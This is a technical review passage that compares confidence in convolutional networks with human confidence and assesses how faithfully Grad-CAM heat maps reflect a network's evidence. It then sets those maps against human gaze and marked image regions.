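Both accounts fit the human data, and nobody can read a person's internal evidence directly. In *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks*, Shekhar and Rahnev (2024) therefore studied CNNs, whose evidence can be inspected. Each network had a single output between 0 and 1. Values below 0.5 meant one answer and higher values meant the other. Confidence was the distance between the output and the end of the scale for the answer not chosen. Choice and confidence came from the same number, so the networks had no separate rule that could ignore the evidence against a choice.

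Shekhar and Rahnev used a four-layer CNN, VGG-19 and ResNet-50, the last two pretrained on ImageNet. For each task, they trained 25 copies of each network on 10,000 images, then searched for three energy levels at which the network's accuracy was about 70%. The table compares the networks with people in earlier experiments.

| Task | People at higher energy | CNNs at higher energy |
|---|---|---|
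| Average tilt of eight striped patches | More confident | More confident |
| Stronger of two overlaid gratings | More confident | More confident |
| Tilt of one patch in noise | Not tested | More confident |
| Average colour of eight patches | Less confident | More confident |

In all four tasks, higher energy increased both the separation and the spread of the networks' evidence. In the three tilt tasks, Shekhar and Rahnev also varied one property at a time in the four-layer network. Higher contrast increased the separation, and higher variability increased the spread. The networks were badly overconfident, with average confidence usually above 0.9, but the effect of energy remained after temperature scaling reduced the average to between 0.74 and 0.78.

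They also looked for a second human pattern that researchers had taken as evidence for the positive-evidence account. When one of two stimuli keeps a fixed contrast and the contrast of the other rises, people become better at telling the two apart. Their confidence becomes a better guide to whether they are right when they choose the varying stimulus, but a worse guide when they choose the fixed one. Each network reproduced this pattern in two of the three tilt tasks. The four-layer network failed to reproduce it with the overlaid gratings, and the two deeper networks failed with the single patch.

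These results show that the positive-evidence rule is not needed to produce either pattern, but people may still use it. The colour task also shows that changes in separation and spread cannot explain all of human confidence. One proposal is that people give less weight to patches whose colour is far from the rest, which the CNNs had no mechanism to do. Doing so would lower the evidence most when the colours vary a lot.

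### Where the bias could come from

Confidence might follow contrast because of training. In *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* (Webb, Miyoshi and colleagues, 2023), networks were trained on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10 photographs at many levels of contrast and noise, with a second output trained to predict whether the network's own label was right. Even with this training in confidence, the networks were more confident about high-contrast, noisy images than about low-contrast, cleaner ones of equal difficulty.

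Webb and colleagues then changed the training images. The difference in confidence was 0.05 with the standard training images, grew to 0.27 when only contrast had varied in training, and reversed when only noise had varied. It disappeared when the ratio of contrast to noise was fixed. The networks had learned which property predicted success in their training images, and still relied on it in a test designed to make it uninformative. People might do the same if they usually see high-contrast objects more accurately, but this experiment did not test people.

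Softmax can also produce a positive-evidence bias by itself, according to Kozyra, O'Neill and Fleming (2026), in *Confidence Is Detection-Like in High-Dimensional Spaces*. With two possible labels, softmax confidence responds equally to evidence for the chosen label and evidence against it. With more labels, it responds more to the chosen one. For a chosen label a and any other label i, the ratio of the two effects is

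$$1 + \sum_{j \neq a,i} e^{\mu (x_j - x_i)}$$

where x is the evidence for each label and μ is the observer's sensitivity. If the unchosen labels all have equal evidence, the ratio is the number of labels minus one, so with ten labels the chosen one counts nine times as much as any other. In CNNs trained on between two and ten digits, the bias did grow with the number of digits. Kozyra and colleagues suggest that people asked to choose between two answers may still be considering many others, in which case the bias would be a reasonable response to a larger question than the experimenter asked. This cannot explain the results for the tilt tasks, because those networks had only two possible answers.

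### RTNet: a network that takes time to decide

An ordinary CNN gives the same output each time it processes the same image, and uses the same amount of computation for easy and hard images. People take longer on hard images and sometimes give a different answer when they see the same image again. *The neural network RTNet exhibits the signatures of human perceptual decision-making* (Rafiei, Shekhar and Rahnev, 2024) presents a CNN that does both.

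RTNet has the same layers as AlexNet, but training gives each weight a range of plausible values instead of a single one. At each step, RTNet draws a random value for every weight from its range, runs the image through the resulting network, and adds the output for each label to a running total. It stops when one total reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 6, outputs of 2.1, 1.7 and 2.4 for the digit 3 would end the process at the third step, provided no other digit had reached 6 first. The label is the digit that reached the threshold, the response time is the number of steps, and the totals at the final step are the evidence used to compute confidence. Lowering the threshold makes the network faster but less accurate, as hurrying does for people.

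To test RTNet, Rafiei and colleagues showed 60 people handwritten digits from 1 to 8 in visual noise, for 300 milliseconds each. People named the digit and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. They saw 480 images twice, with less noise in half of the images and instructions to favour either speed or accuracy. On average, they gave a different answer the second time for 36% of the images, compared with 20% for RTNet.

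RTNet also predicted which images people would find hard. Across images, its confidence correlated with individual people's confidence 65% as strongly as each person's confidence correlated with that of the rest of the group. For response times, the figure was 80%. Three other networks that can vary their processing time did worse on both measures. Part of RTNet's success arose because both it and people did worse with more noise. Its noise levels and thresholds had also been adjusted to match average human accuracy.

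### Seven rules for eight digits

*Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation* (Shekhar, Fung and colleagues, 2025) uses data from the same 60 people to examine how a person might turn evidence for eight digits into one confidence rating. The study applied seven rules to RTNet's final totals and, for each person and rule, fitted three cut-offs to convert the result into a rating from 1 to 4.

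Three of the rules use the totals directly. The other four use the probability of each digit given all eight totals. To calculate these probabilities, Shekhar and colleagues ran 9,520 other digit images through RTNet and measured how the totals were distributed for each digit. Softmax uses a fixed formula that does not depend on these distributions.

In the table, z₁ and z₂ are the largest and second-largest totals, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the chosen digit and the next most probable one. The last column compares the rules by AIC, which measures how badly a model fits and adds a penalty for each parameter. All seven rules had three parameters, so the differences in AIC come only from the fit.

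| Rule | Confidence | AIC points behind the best rule |
|---|---|---|
| Top-two difference in evidence | z₁ − z₂ | 0 |
| Chosen probability against the average of the rest | p₁ − (1 − p₁)/7 | 11.6 |
| Top-two difference in probability | p₁ − p₂ | 15.7 |
| Negative entropy | Σ p ln p | 22.4 |
| Positive evidence | z₁ | 58.7 |
| Softmax | e^z₁ / Σ e^z | 69.8 |
| Probability of the chosen digit | p₁ | 80.6 |

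The best-fitting rule computes confidence as the difference in evidence between the two options with the most evidence. It led the second-best rule by an average of 11.6 points, which means the ratings are about 337 times as likely under the best rule. The 95% confidence interval for this lead is 4.3 to 18.2, so the order of the leading rules is less certain than their large lead over the softmax and positive-evidence rules.

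An invented set of totals shows how the winning rule differs from softmax:

| Digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.5 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 |

Both rules choose the digit 3. The top-two difference is 4.0 − 3.0 = 1.0, and softmax confidence is 0.57. If the other six totals all rose to 3.0, softmax confidence would fall to 0.28. If they all became very low, it would rise to 0.73. The top-two difference would stay at 1.0 in both cases, because it depends only on the totals for the 3 and the 8, the two highest.

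With two labels, softmax depends only on the difference between their totals, so the two rules rank images identically. With eight labels, they rank images in nearly the same order if the totals are multiplied by a large number, because softmax then gives almost no weight to labels below the top two. The study tested softmax at only one scale, so the poor fit is evidence against softmax at that scale, but not at every scale.

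No rule reproduced people's ratings completely. On wrong answers, people's average confidence was 2.68 for the easier images and 2.74 for the harder ones. The top-two difference predicted 2.82 and 2.96, and softmax predicted 3.00 and 3.01. All seven rules also predicted higher confidence when people tried to be accurate instead of fast, but people's ratings hardly changed. Earlier studies found that confidence rose, so Shekhar and colleagues suspect that the speed instructions had little effect in such a complicated task.

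A larger uncertainty is that the rules used RTNet's evidence, and a different rule might fit people best if their evidence is distributed differently. Earlier studies with three alternatives favoured probability-based rules, but Shekhar and colleagues note that those studies did not test rules that use raw evidence.

### From noisy digits to degraded photographs

The finding most likely to carry over to photographs is that confidence can differ even when accuracy is the same. The networks that Webb and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 photographs showed this too. If confidence is lower for one kind of degradation than for another, the cause may therefore be a difference in contrast or variability rather than in difficulty.

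It is less certain that people would use the top-two difference for photographs. Everyone in the experiment knew that the answer was one of eight digits, and the only degradation was noise. A blurred photograph may show an animal that fits several labels or none, and the background can help identify it. Blur and low resolution also remove detail instead of adding random variation, so they could affect the spread of evidence differently. ImageNet-16H would be a good dataset for testing the seven rules because it already includes human confidence ratings.

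In the digit results, the rule that best fitted human confidence ratings was the difference in strength between two labels, which uses less of the available evidence than softmax does. This makes it harder to explain the two confidence values for Kabgere's airplane by saying that the human rating reflects an understanding of what an airplane is, while the network's softmax confidence reflects only the strength of certain features. Shekhar and colleagues suggest that softmax may be the more informative measure for judging a network's performance.

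People can understand what they see even if their confidence follows a simple rule. The rule describes how evidence becomes a rating, but not where the evidence comes from, and a person's evidence for "airplane" may include the knowledge that airplanes have wings and fly. Recognising handwritten digits requires little knowledge of this kind, so digits are a poor test of how much it contributes.

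## What a Grad-CAM map measures

Researchers often use Grad-CAM, the method behind Kabgere's heat maps, to find out which part of a picture supplied a CNN's evidence for a label. In a network like Kabgere's, a Grad-CAM map can break down the class score exactly by location. But each location covers a large part of a 32×32 picture, and the map does not show whether the evidence there was texture or shape.

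### From a class score to a heat map

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, start from the score y that a network gives to one class before the softmax, and from the feature maps of one layer, usually the last convolutional one. Let A^k_ij be the value of feature map k in row i and column j. The gradient ∂y/∂A^k_ij is the rate at which the score would rise if that one value rose slightly. Averaging the gradients over all Z cells of a feature map gives the map a single weight:

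$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Grad-CAM then adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative totals to zero:

$$L_{ij} = \max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Bigr)$$

Finally, the program enlarges this small grid to the size of the picture by interpolation and displays it as colours.

Setting negative totals to zero removes places that lowered the score. Selvaraju and colleagues found that without this step, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the object in question. Programs usually rescale each map so that its highest value is 1. Readers can therefore use brightness to compare places within a picture, but not between pictures. After rescaling, the maps for Kabgere's two automobiles would peak at the same colour, although the network was far more confident about one than the other.

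### What the first human tests measured

Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM with human participants, but only in combination with two older methods, Guided Backpropagation and Deconvolution. These methods pass a modified gradient back to the pixels and produce sharp images of edges and surface detail. Multiplying one of these images by the enlarged Grad-CAM map keeps the detail only where the map is bright. The combination with Guided Backpropagation is called Guided Grad-CAM.

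In one test, 43 online workers looked at visualisations of photographs that contained two kinds of object, and decided which of the two each visualisation showed. They were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with Guided Backpropagation alone. If they had to pick one of the two, guessing would give 50%, so the Guided Backpropagation visualisations were useless alone and slightly helpful with the Grad-CAM map added. Adding the map to Deconvolution raised accuracy from 53.33% to 61.23%. This is the same as the figure for Guided Grad-CAM, which the paper calls the best of the four methods, so one of the two figures may be a misprint.

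In another test, 54 workers compared visualisations from VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet for photographs that both networks had labelled correctly. They rated which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to 2. VGG-16's average advantage was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation.

These tests measured whether people could recognise a class from a visualisation and whether they trusted the better network more. Neither test used the plain heat map or compared a visualisation with the network's computation. A method that outlined the named object would do well in the first test, whichever parts of the image the network had used.

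Selvaraju and colleagues checked faithfulness separately by covering patches of a photograph and recording how much the class score changed. Over 2,510 photographs, these changes had an average rank correlation of 0.254 with the Grad-CAM maps, compared with 0.168 for the older Guided Backpropagation method. Grad-CAM's agreement was still weak, but some mismatch is likely even for a good map because a covering patch adds new edges to the image.

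### One weight for a whole feature map

Giving each feature map a single weight assumes that a feature counts the same wherever it appears. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, show how this can mislead. Take one feature map with only two cells:

| | First cell | Second cell |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 3 | 1 |
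| Gradient | −1 | 3 |
| Grad-CAM: activation times average gradient | 3 | 1 |
| HiResCAM: activation times own gradient | −3 | 3 |

The average gradient is 1, so Grad-CAM shows 3 and 1 and favours the first cell. HiResCAM, proposed by Draelos and Carin, multiplies each activation by its own gradient and gets −3 and 3, which shows that the first cell counted against the class. After negative values are set to zero, the brightest cell in the Grad-CAM map is blank in the HiResCAM map.

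Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM values are correct when a single linear layer follows the last feature maps and has a separate weight for every cell. The gradient at each cell is then its weight, so gradient times activation is exactly what the cell adds to the score. In the example, the two cells add −3 and 3, so the feature map contributes nothing overall. The proof does not cover earlier layers or networks such as VGG-16, which have several layers between the last feature maps and the score. In those cases, neither method is guaranteed to highlight only places that the network used.

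People may still prefer the Grad-CAM maps. Draelos and Carin made 250 pairs of maps with a modified ResNet-34 that had a separate weight for each cell, and five workers compared each pair. For most classes, the workers judged the Grad-CAM maps to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object. For dogs, they chose the Grad-CAM map as the larger one in 71% of answers and the HiResCAM map in 14%. Across all the test photographs, the Grad-CAM maps also overlapped slightly better with the objects' outlines. A map that covers more of the dog looks like a better explanation of "dog", even if the network used only part of the animal.

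### Why a ResNet is an exception

The step in which a ResNet averages each of its final feature maps is called global average pooling. If w_k is the class's weight for feature map k and b is a constant, the score is

$$y = b + \sum_k w_k\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij} = b + \sum_{i,j}\Bigl(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}\Bigr)$$

If a network ends in global average pooling followed by a single linear layer, every cell of feature map k affects the class score through the same average. The gradient is therefore w_k/Z in every cell, where w_k is the map's weight in the linear layer and Z is the number of cells. Averaging these equal gradients doesn't change them, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map up to scale. Draelos and Carin name ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets as networks of this kind.

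The right-hand side of the equation shows what the map then contains. The expression in brackets is the amount that one cell adds to the score. Here is an invented example with four cells, two feature maps and a constant of 0.5:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map with weight 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Feature map with weight −1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Amount added to the score | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
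| Value in the Grad-CAM map | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The four amounts and the constant add up to a score of 2.5. The map splits this score by location but leaves out the constant and the negative amount from cell 2. Cell 4 is also blank, because its evidence for and against the class cancelled out.

This result holds only for the feature maps that the network averages, which in a ResNet are the output of the last block. The last convolution inside that block comes before the network adds the shortcut connection and sets negative values to zero. Gradients there can differ from cell to cell, so the result is not guaranteed for maps computed from that convolution. If Kabgere used the output of the last block, the HiResCAM criticism does not apply to those maps.

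### Sixteen numbers for 1,024 pixels

An exact split by location is less informative when the locations are large. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) reports that the last layer typically has a grid of 7×7 or 14×14 cells for a picture 224 pixels wide. In a 7×7 grid, each cell corresponds to 32×32 pixels, the size of a whole CIFAR-10 picture.

A ResNet-18 adapted to small pictures keeps the full 32×32 grid through its first stage and then halves it three times, to 16×16, 8×8 and 4×4. A map from the last layer therefore consists of 16 numbers spread over 1,024 pixels, one for each 8×8 block. If a bird's head is about eight pixels wide, its beak and the rest of the head may share a block. Interpolation smooths the colours between blocks but adds no information about what lies inside each block.

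Each cell also draws on pixels well outside its own block. A 3×3 filter extends one cell beyond the centre in every direction, so each layer widens the area by two cells of the grid it works on. These cells stand for more pixels as the grid becomes coarser. For the adapted ResNet-18, the areas work out as follows:

| Part of the network | Grid | Width of the area behind one cell |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 32×32 | 3 pixels |
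| Stage 1 | 32×32 | 11 pixels |
| Stage 2 | 16×16 | 25 pixels |
| Stage 3 | 8×8 | 53 pixels |
| Stage 4 | 4×4 | 109 pixels |

By the last stage, the area each cell covers is more than three times as wide as the picture, so each of the 16 cells can draw on every pixel. Pixels near the middle of that area usually have the most influence, because more paths through the filters connect them to the cell. A bright cell over a wing therefore suggests that the evidence was near the wing, but does not prove it. The exact breakdown of the score gives the contribution of each cell, not of each pixel.

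Grad-CAM can also use an earlier layer, such as the third stage, which would give an 8×8 grid. But the proof does not apply there, and Domeniconi and colleagues note that maps from early layers are often noisy and less specific to the class. Their method, RefineCAM, multiplies the maps from several layers, so a region stays bright only if it is bright in all of them. This can sharpen a coarse map, but it cannot recover a region that one of the maps left out.

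### Randomised weights

A map that explains a trained network should change if the network loses what it has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, from the last layer back to the first, and compared the maps before and after. They also compared maps from normally trained networks with maps from networks trained on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise.

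Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests, and Adebayo and colleagues concluded that it passes. But Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps hardly changed when the weights became random. Some of the maps they examined looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks contours without any training. This weakens the evidence from the original human tests, because people had found Guided Grad-CAM the most helpful version.

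Grad-CAM's result was not completely clear. On one measure of image similarity, its maps for an ImageNet network stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two guided methods. *AgroVisNet* (2026), a paper on a small network for plant diseases, found a clearer change. When it randomised the classifier and the last stage of the network, the Grad-CAM maps became almost uniform.

Passing this test is a weak requirement. In a ResNet, the map is a sum weighted by the last layer's weights, so randomising those weights will almost certainly change the map. The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and found that Guided Backpropagation passed too.

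Consistency between networks is a similarly weak requirement. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) trained networks to predict people's judgements of whether images were authentic, using ten random starting points for each design. Grad-CAM maps from networks of the same design agreed closely. The maps therefore did not depend on one particular training run, but ten networks can all produce the same misleading map.

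### Deleting the highlighted pixels

A deletion test removes pixels from the picture, starting where the map is brightest, and records the probability of the class after each step. If the map is faithful, the probability should fall quickly, so a low average is good. An insertion test starts with an empty or blurred picture and restores the pixels in the same order, so a high average is good. Average drop measures how much confidence the network loses when only the highlighted part of the picture is kept.

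*BarkNet-Lite* (2026), on tree bark, and *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), on hand signs, each used all three measures on 200 pictures. Both compared Grad-CAM with Grad-CAM++, a later version that weights the gradients differently.

| Pictures and method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Average drop (lower is better) |
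|---|---|---|---|
| Bark, Grad-CAM | 0.298 | 0.476 | 6.6% |
| Bark, Grad-CAM++ | 0.306 | 0.454 | 35.2% |
| Hand signs, Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 | 53.7% |
| Hand signs, Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 | 97.4% |

Grad-CAM did better on every measure, although its maps were less sharp. But on bark, a random map scored 0.342 for deletion, so the Grad-CAM map was only a little better than chance. *BarkNet-Lite* attributes this to texture, which covers the whole trunk, so removing any one part leaves evidence elsewhere. This explanation is plausible, but a poor map would give the same result.

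The large differences in average drop are less convincing than they look because, as Domeniconi and colleagues point out, a map that highlights the entire picture removes nothing and so gets the best possible score. Grad-CAM maps of hand signs covered the whole hand and some of the background, while Grad-CAM++ maps covered little more than the fingers. The sign-language paper argues that the network did use the wider context, but average drop cannot distinguish this explanation from an advantage for broad maps. Deletion and insertion use only the order of the pixels, so they are better evidence for Grad-CAM here, especially on the hand signs.

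Domeniconi and colleagues also checked the measures against pictures in which the relevant pixels were known. They placed circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds that gave no clue to the shape, and trained four networks to about 99% accuracy. Average drop agreed least with the true location of the shapes. ROAD, an improved deletion test that blends removed pixels into their surroundings, agreed better. But it depends only on how the map ranks the pixels, so a map that fades gradually can score the same as one with a sharp boundary. The "true" maps are also imperfect because they mark the whole figure, while a network might recognise a triangle from a single corner.

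The choice of replacement pixels matters even more for degraded pictures. The sign-language paper replaced pixels with a blurred version of the picture. If the picture is already blurred, this removes little information, and the probability may hardly fall even when the map is right. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of these methods, notes that papers also differ in the layer, input size and thresholds they use, which makes their results hard to compare.

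### Highlights in places the network could not use

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network that could not use the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the picture, so part of the correct explanation for its output was known in advance. They took a design based on VGG-16 and permanently set to zero all the weights connecting the bottom nine of the 14 rows of final cells to the rest of the network. The network still classified 66.5% of ImageNet validation photographs correctly, compared with 71.5% without this restriction.

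Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested it on pictures with two animals of the same kind, one above the other. The blocked strip contained most of the lower animal, and on average it still held about 22% of the Grad-CAM map's magnitude (the square root of its summed squares). A uniform map would have had 49% there, so Grad-CAM favoured the part that the network used but did not exclude the rest.

HiResCAM highlighted nothing in the blocked strip, but its maps were blank over the whole bottom 61% of the picture, including a large area that did affect the output. The cells in the top five rows draw on pixels further down, and the maps assigned all of that evidence to the top. A ResNet avoids the false highlights that come from averaging unequal gradients, but its maps can misplace evidence in the same way, because its cells also draw on wide areas.

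The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network trained on pictures in which a marker accompanied one class. The network was 98% accurate with the marker and 63% accurate without it. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM map was at the marker in every marked picture, but it was also at the marker's usual position in 92% of pictures without one. The textbook presents this as an advantage, since the map exposes the network's shortcut even when the marker is missing. But it is a problem for someone who wants to explain a single answer, because the map points to a place where the picture contains no marker.

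### Maps of noisy and blurred pictures

Grad-CAM maps often change when a picture is degraded. *CF-CAM* (2025) added increasing amounts of noise to pictures and compared the maps with those for the clean versions. Of the four related methods it tested, Grad-CAM was the least stable and the paper's own method was the most stable. In examples from lung images, the regions that Grad-CAM highlighted shifted and spread out.

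*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) tested three gradient methods, including Grad-CAM++ and a version of Grad-CAM for vision transformers, on a network that detects AI-generated images. A small amount of noise, with a standard deviation of 0.03, changed the ranking of pixels almost arbitrarily in all three methods' maps. None of the three predicted the effect of changes to the image better than a map with the same value everywhere. That constant map is perfectly stable, so stability alone does not show that a map is good.

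Blur has similar effects. In *Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning*, Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2020) found that the maps differed more from the original maps as they increased blur, shifted the colours or changed the lighting from day to night. In their example of a man holding a fish, enough blur made the map for the label "fish" highlight the man, and further training on blurred pictures did not correct this.

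Zhang and colleagues call a map faithful if it resembles the map for the clean picture, which is different from accurately reflecting the network's computation. Blur may have removed the fish's scales and fins, so that the network relied on the man instead, perhaps because people often hold fish in photographs. A map that highlights him would then be accurate. To test this, one could cover the man and the fish in turn in the blurred picture and compare how much the score for "fish" falls.

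For a ResNet, the breakdown of the score by cell is exact for any picture, clean or degraded. So if noise rearranges a last-layer map, the amounts that the cells add to the score have changed too, and the network is using the picture differently even if the label stays the same.

Zhang and colleagues address this by training the network so that its map for a degraded picture matches its map for the clean one. In their user studies, people did better at their tasks with these maps and found them more truthful. But because the network has been trained to match the maps, their resemblance no longer shows that it recognises both pictures in the same way. Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which researchers deliberately trained networks to produce misleading Grad-CAM maps.

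### Where the evidence was, and what it was

Even a perfectly located map would not separate texture from shape. Each of the 16 numbers in a ResNet-18's map is a sum over 512 feature maps. Suppose one feature map responds to mottled fur and another to pointed corners. A cell totals 4 whether fur adds 3 and corners add 1 or the other way round, so the heat map is identical in both cases. The deer_00 map therefore could not show which of Kabgere's two descriptions of it was right.

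A researcher could look at the 512 amounts before adding them up, but would need to know what each feature map responds to. Finer maps help in some cases. Lu and colleagues applied layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score back through the layers to individual pixels, to cue-conflict pictures. High values along a cat's outline would suggest shape, and high values across the elephant skin inside it would suggest texture. However, many pixels belong to both, since fur continues up to the edge of an ear. Selvaraju and colleagues used Guided Grad-CAM to show the stripes, ears and eyes behind the label "tiger cat", but the detail in Guided Grad-CAM maps hardly depends on what the network has learned.

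A Grad-CAM map also does not show why one label scored higher than another. It explains the score of a single class, whereas the label depends on which class scores highest. Fur that adds 3 to the scores for both "cat" and "dog" appears in both maps but does not affect which of the two scores higher. *CASE* (2025) found that many methods of this type produce nearly identical maps for different classes.

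Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a cat and a dog so slightly that people would not notice, and VGG-16 labelled it "airliner" with a confidence above 0.9999. The Grad-CAM maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" still highlighted the right animals. They present this as robustness, but it also means that a map can look like a convincing explanation of a label to which the network gives almost no probability.

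In a ResNet, subtracting the "dog" map from the "cat" map, before setting negative values to zero, would show which cells favoured "cat" over "dog". This is more useful than a map for one class, but it still shows only locations.

To find out which features a network used, researchers have to change the pictures or the training. Selvaraju and colleagues did this with a network that distinguished doctors from nurses. Its maps highlighted faces and hair, which suggested that it was using gender, although it could also have been using glasses, masks or expressions. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses and retrained the network, its accuracy on a more balanced test rose from 82% to 90%, which was evidence that the original network had relied on gender.

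## Gaze, marked regions and stated reasons beside network maps

A Grad-CAM map shows where a network found evidence for a label. To find out whether a person used the same evidence, researchers need a record of how the person recognised the picture. They use four kinds, which do not always agree:

- Eye fixations are the pauses between eye movements. They show where someone looked for detail, but people can recognise much of a picture without looking straight at it, and they also look at things that have no bearing on the label.
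- Marked regions are the parts of a picture that people select as important. They show what people believe mattered.
- Sufficient regions are parts from which people can still name the object when the experimenter hides the rest. This measure does not depend on what people believe about themselves.
- Verbal reasons can name a feature, such as wings, which a map cannot do. But people may work out a reason after they have answered.

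Kabgere collected only verbal reasons and a one-word description of where each person had focused.

### Where people look in low-resolution pictures

Judd and colleagues tracked the eyes of 64 people as they looked at 168 photographs. Each photograph had eight versions, with resolutions from 4 to 512 pixels high, all enlarged to the same size on the screen. Each person saw each photograph at only one resolution, for three seconds, and eight people saw each version. They did not have to name anything, though a memory test at the end encouraged them to pay attention.

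To measure agreement, the researchers combined the fixations of seven viewers into a smooth map and used it to predict where the eighth had looked. The score is an AUROC, the probability that the map gives a higher value to a place the eighth person fixated than to a place they did not. For comparison, the researchers used a centre map, which has its highest values in the middle and is the same for every picture. The table gives the scores for each viewer's first four fixations.

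| Height in pixels | Map from other viewers | Centre map |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 16 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| 32 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| 512 | 0.92 | 0.84 |

Agreement between people rose until the pictures were about 32 pixels high and then levelled off, but the centre map kept getting worse. People therefore seem to agree for different reasons at different resolutions. In coarse pictures they all look near the middle, whatever the picture shows. In sharp ones they look at the same objects, which may be anywhere. At 32 pixels, knowing where other people had looked in that particular picture improved the score by only 0.02. (The centre map's lead at 4 and 8 pixels is partly an artefact, because seven people's fixations make a rough map, and smoothing it more raises its score.)

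Photographers tend to put important things in the middle, viewers expect to find them there, and eyes tend to rest pointing straight ahead. Judd and colleagues suggest another reason why the pull towards the middle is stronger at low resolution. Vision is sharp only near the point of gaze, so people have to move their eyes to see fine detail elsewhere. A picture 32 pixels high, enlarged as in this experiment, contains no detail finer than one cycle per degree, and people can see detail that coarse even at the picture's edges. Someone looking at the middle can see a wing near the edge as well as if they looked straight at it, so their gaze does not show whether the wing helped them.

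Where people look in a low-resolution picture still depends somewhat on its content. Fixations on the 32-pixel versions predicted where other people looked in the 512-pixel versions with a score of 0.87, while the centre map scored 0.84.

### Why central gaze inflates overlap

If people look near the middle of most pictures, their gaze will overlap with any map that is also brightest there. Suppose a human map and a network map each mark 5% of a picture. The marks would share about 5% of their area on average if both fell at random anywhere in the picture, but about 20% if both fell at random within the central quarter, even though neither would depend on what the picture showed.

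*Human versus Computer Vision* (Sirotkina, 2026) shows how much this matters for models that predict gaze. In one of the datasets, webcams recorded where 2,993 American adults looked in 83 news images. When the comparison places came from anywhere in the image, a centre map scored 0.715 and the best of six models scored 0.692. Sirotkina then took the comparison places from people's gaze on other images, which removes the advantage of predicting the middle. The centre map fell to 0.502, about chance, and the models scored between 0.513 and 0.543. Researchers could apply the same correction when comparing attribution maps with gaze.

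A map's smoothness also affects how well it matches human gaze. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) blurred the attention maps of several VLMs before comparing them with human fixations. The match improved for every model, by 3.5 to 14.4 percentage points of the human ceiling, but the ranking of the models stayed the same. A coarse Grad-CAM map may therefore match gaze better than a detailed pixel map of the same network just because it is smoother.

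### Three human maps of the same scenes

In *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas* (2023), Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues tested whether the result also depends on how researchers obtain the human map. Twenty-five people sorted 60 photographs into six categories: lighthouses and windmills (objects), offices and dining rooms (indoor scenes), and deserts and wheat fields (landscapes). They went through the photographs three times. First, they only chose a category while a camera tracked their eyes. Then they deliberately looked at the areas that mattered most for their choice. Finally, they outlined the most relevant area with a mouse.

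The network was a ResNet-152 trained on 365 kinds of scene. The researchers kept the strongest 5% of each human map and each Grad-CAM map and measured the share of this area that the two had in common.

| Human map compared with Grad-CAM | Objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze while choosing a category | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Deliberate gaze | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Drawn outline | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.06 |

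Overlap was highest for objects, where a single thing determines the category. For landscapes, the drawn outlines overlapped with Grad-CAM about as much as two randomly placed areas would. The three human maps overlapped more with one another (0.45 on average) than with Grad-CAM (0.27). But all three human maps came from the same 25 people, who may have looked back at places they remembered, so maps from different groups might overlap less.

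The correlation between whole maps, without the 5% cut-off, was about 0.55 for drawn outlines and 0.3 for gaze, and did not differ significantly between scene types. For landscapes, drawn outlines therefore matched Grad-CAM worst on the 5% measure and best on the correlation. Some people outlined all the sand in a desert and others only a small patch, so the strongest 5% of the combined drawing may be fairly arbitrary. Müller and colleagues argue that the 5% measure compares the main focus, while the correlation compares how attention is spread over the whole picture.

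In individual maps, Grad-CAM tended to highlight the lower part of a lighthouse or windmill, whereas people looked at and outlined the more distinctive upper part. In a picture of a lighthouse in a city, Grad-CAM highlighted a car. People also looked at irrelevant things, such as boats near a lighthouse, and toward the centre of landscapes even when nothing informative was there. Grad-CAM showed no sign of this central bias, so central gaze probably lowered the overlap between people's gaze and the Grad-CAM maps in this study rather than inflating it.

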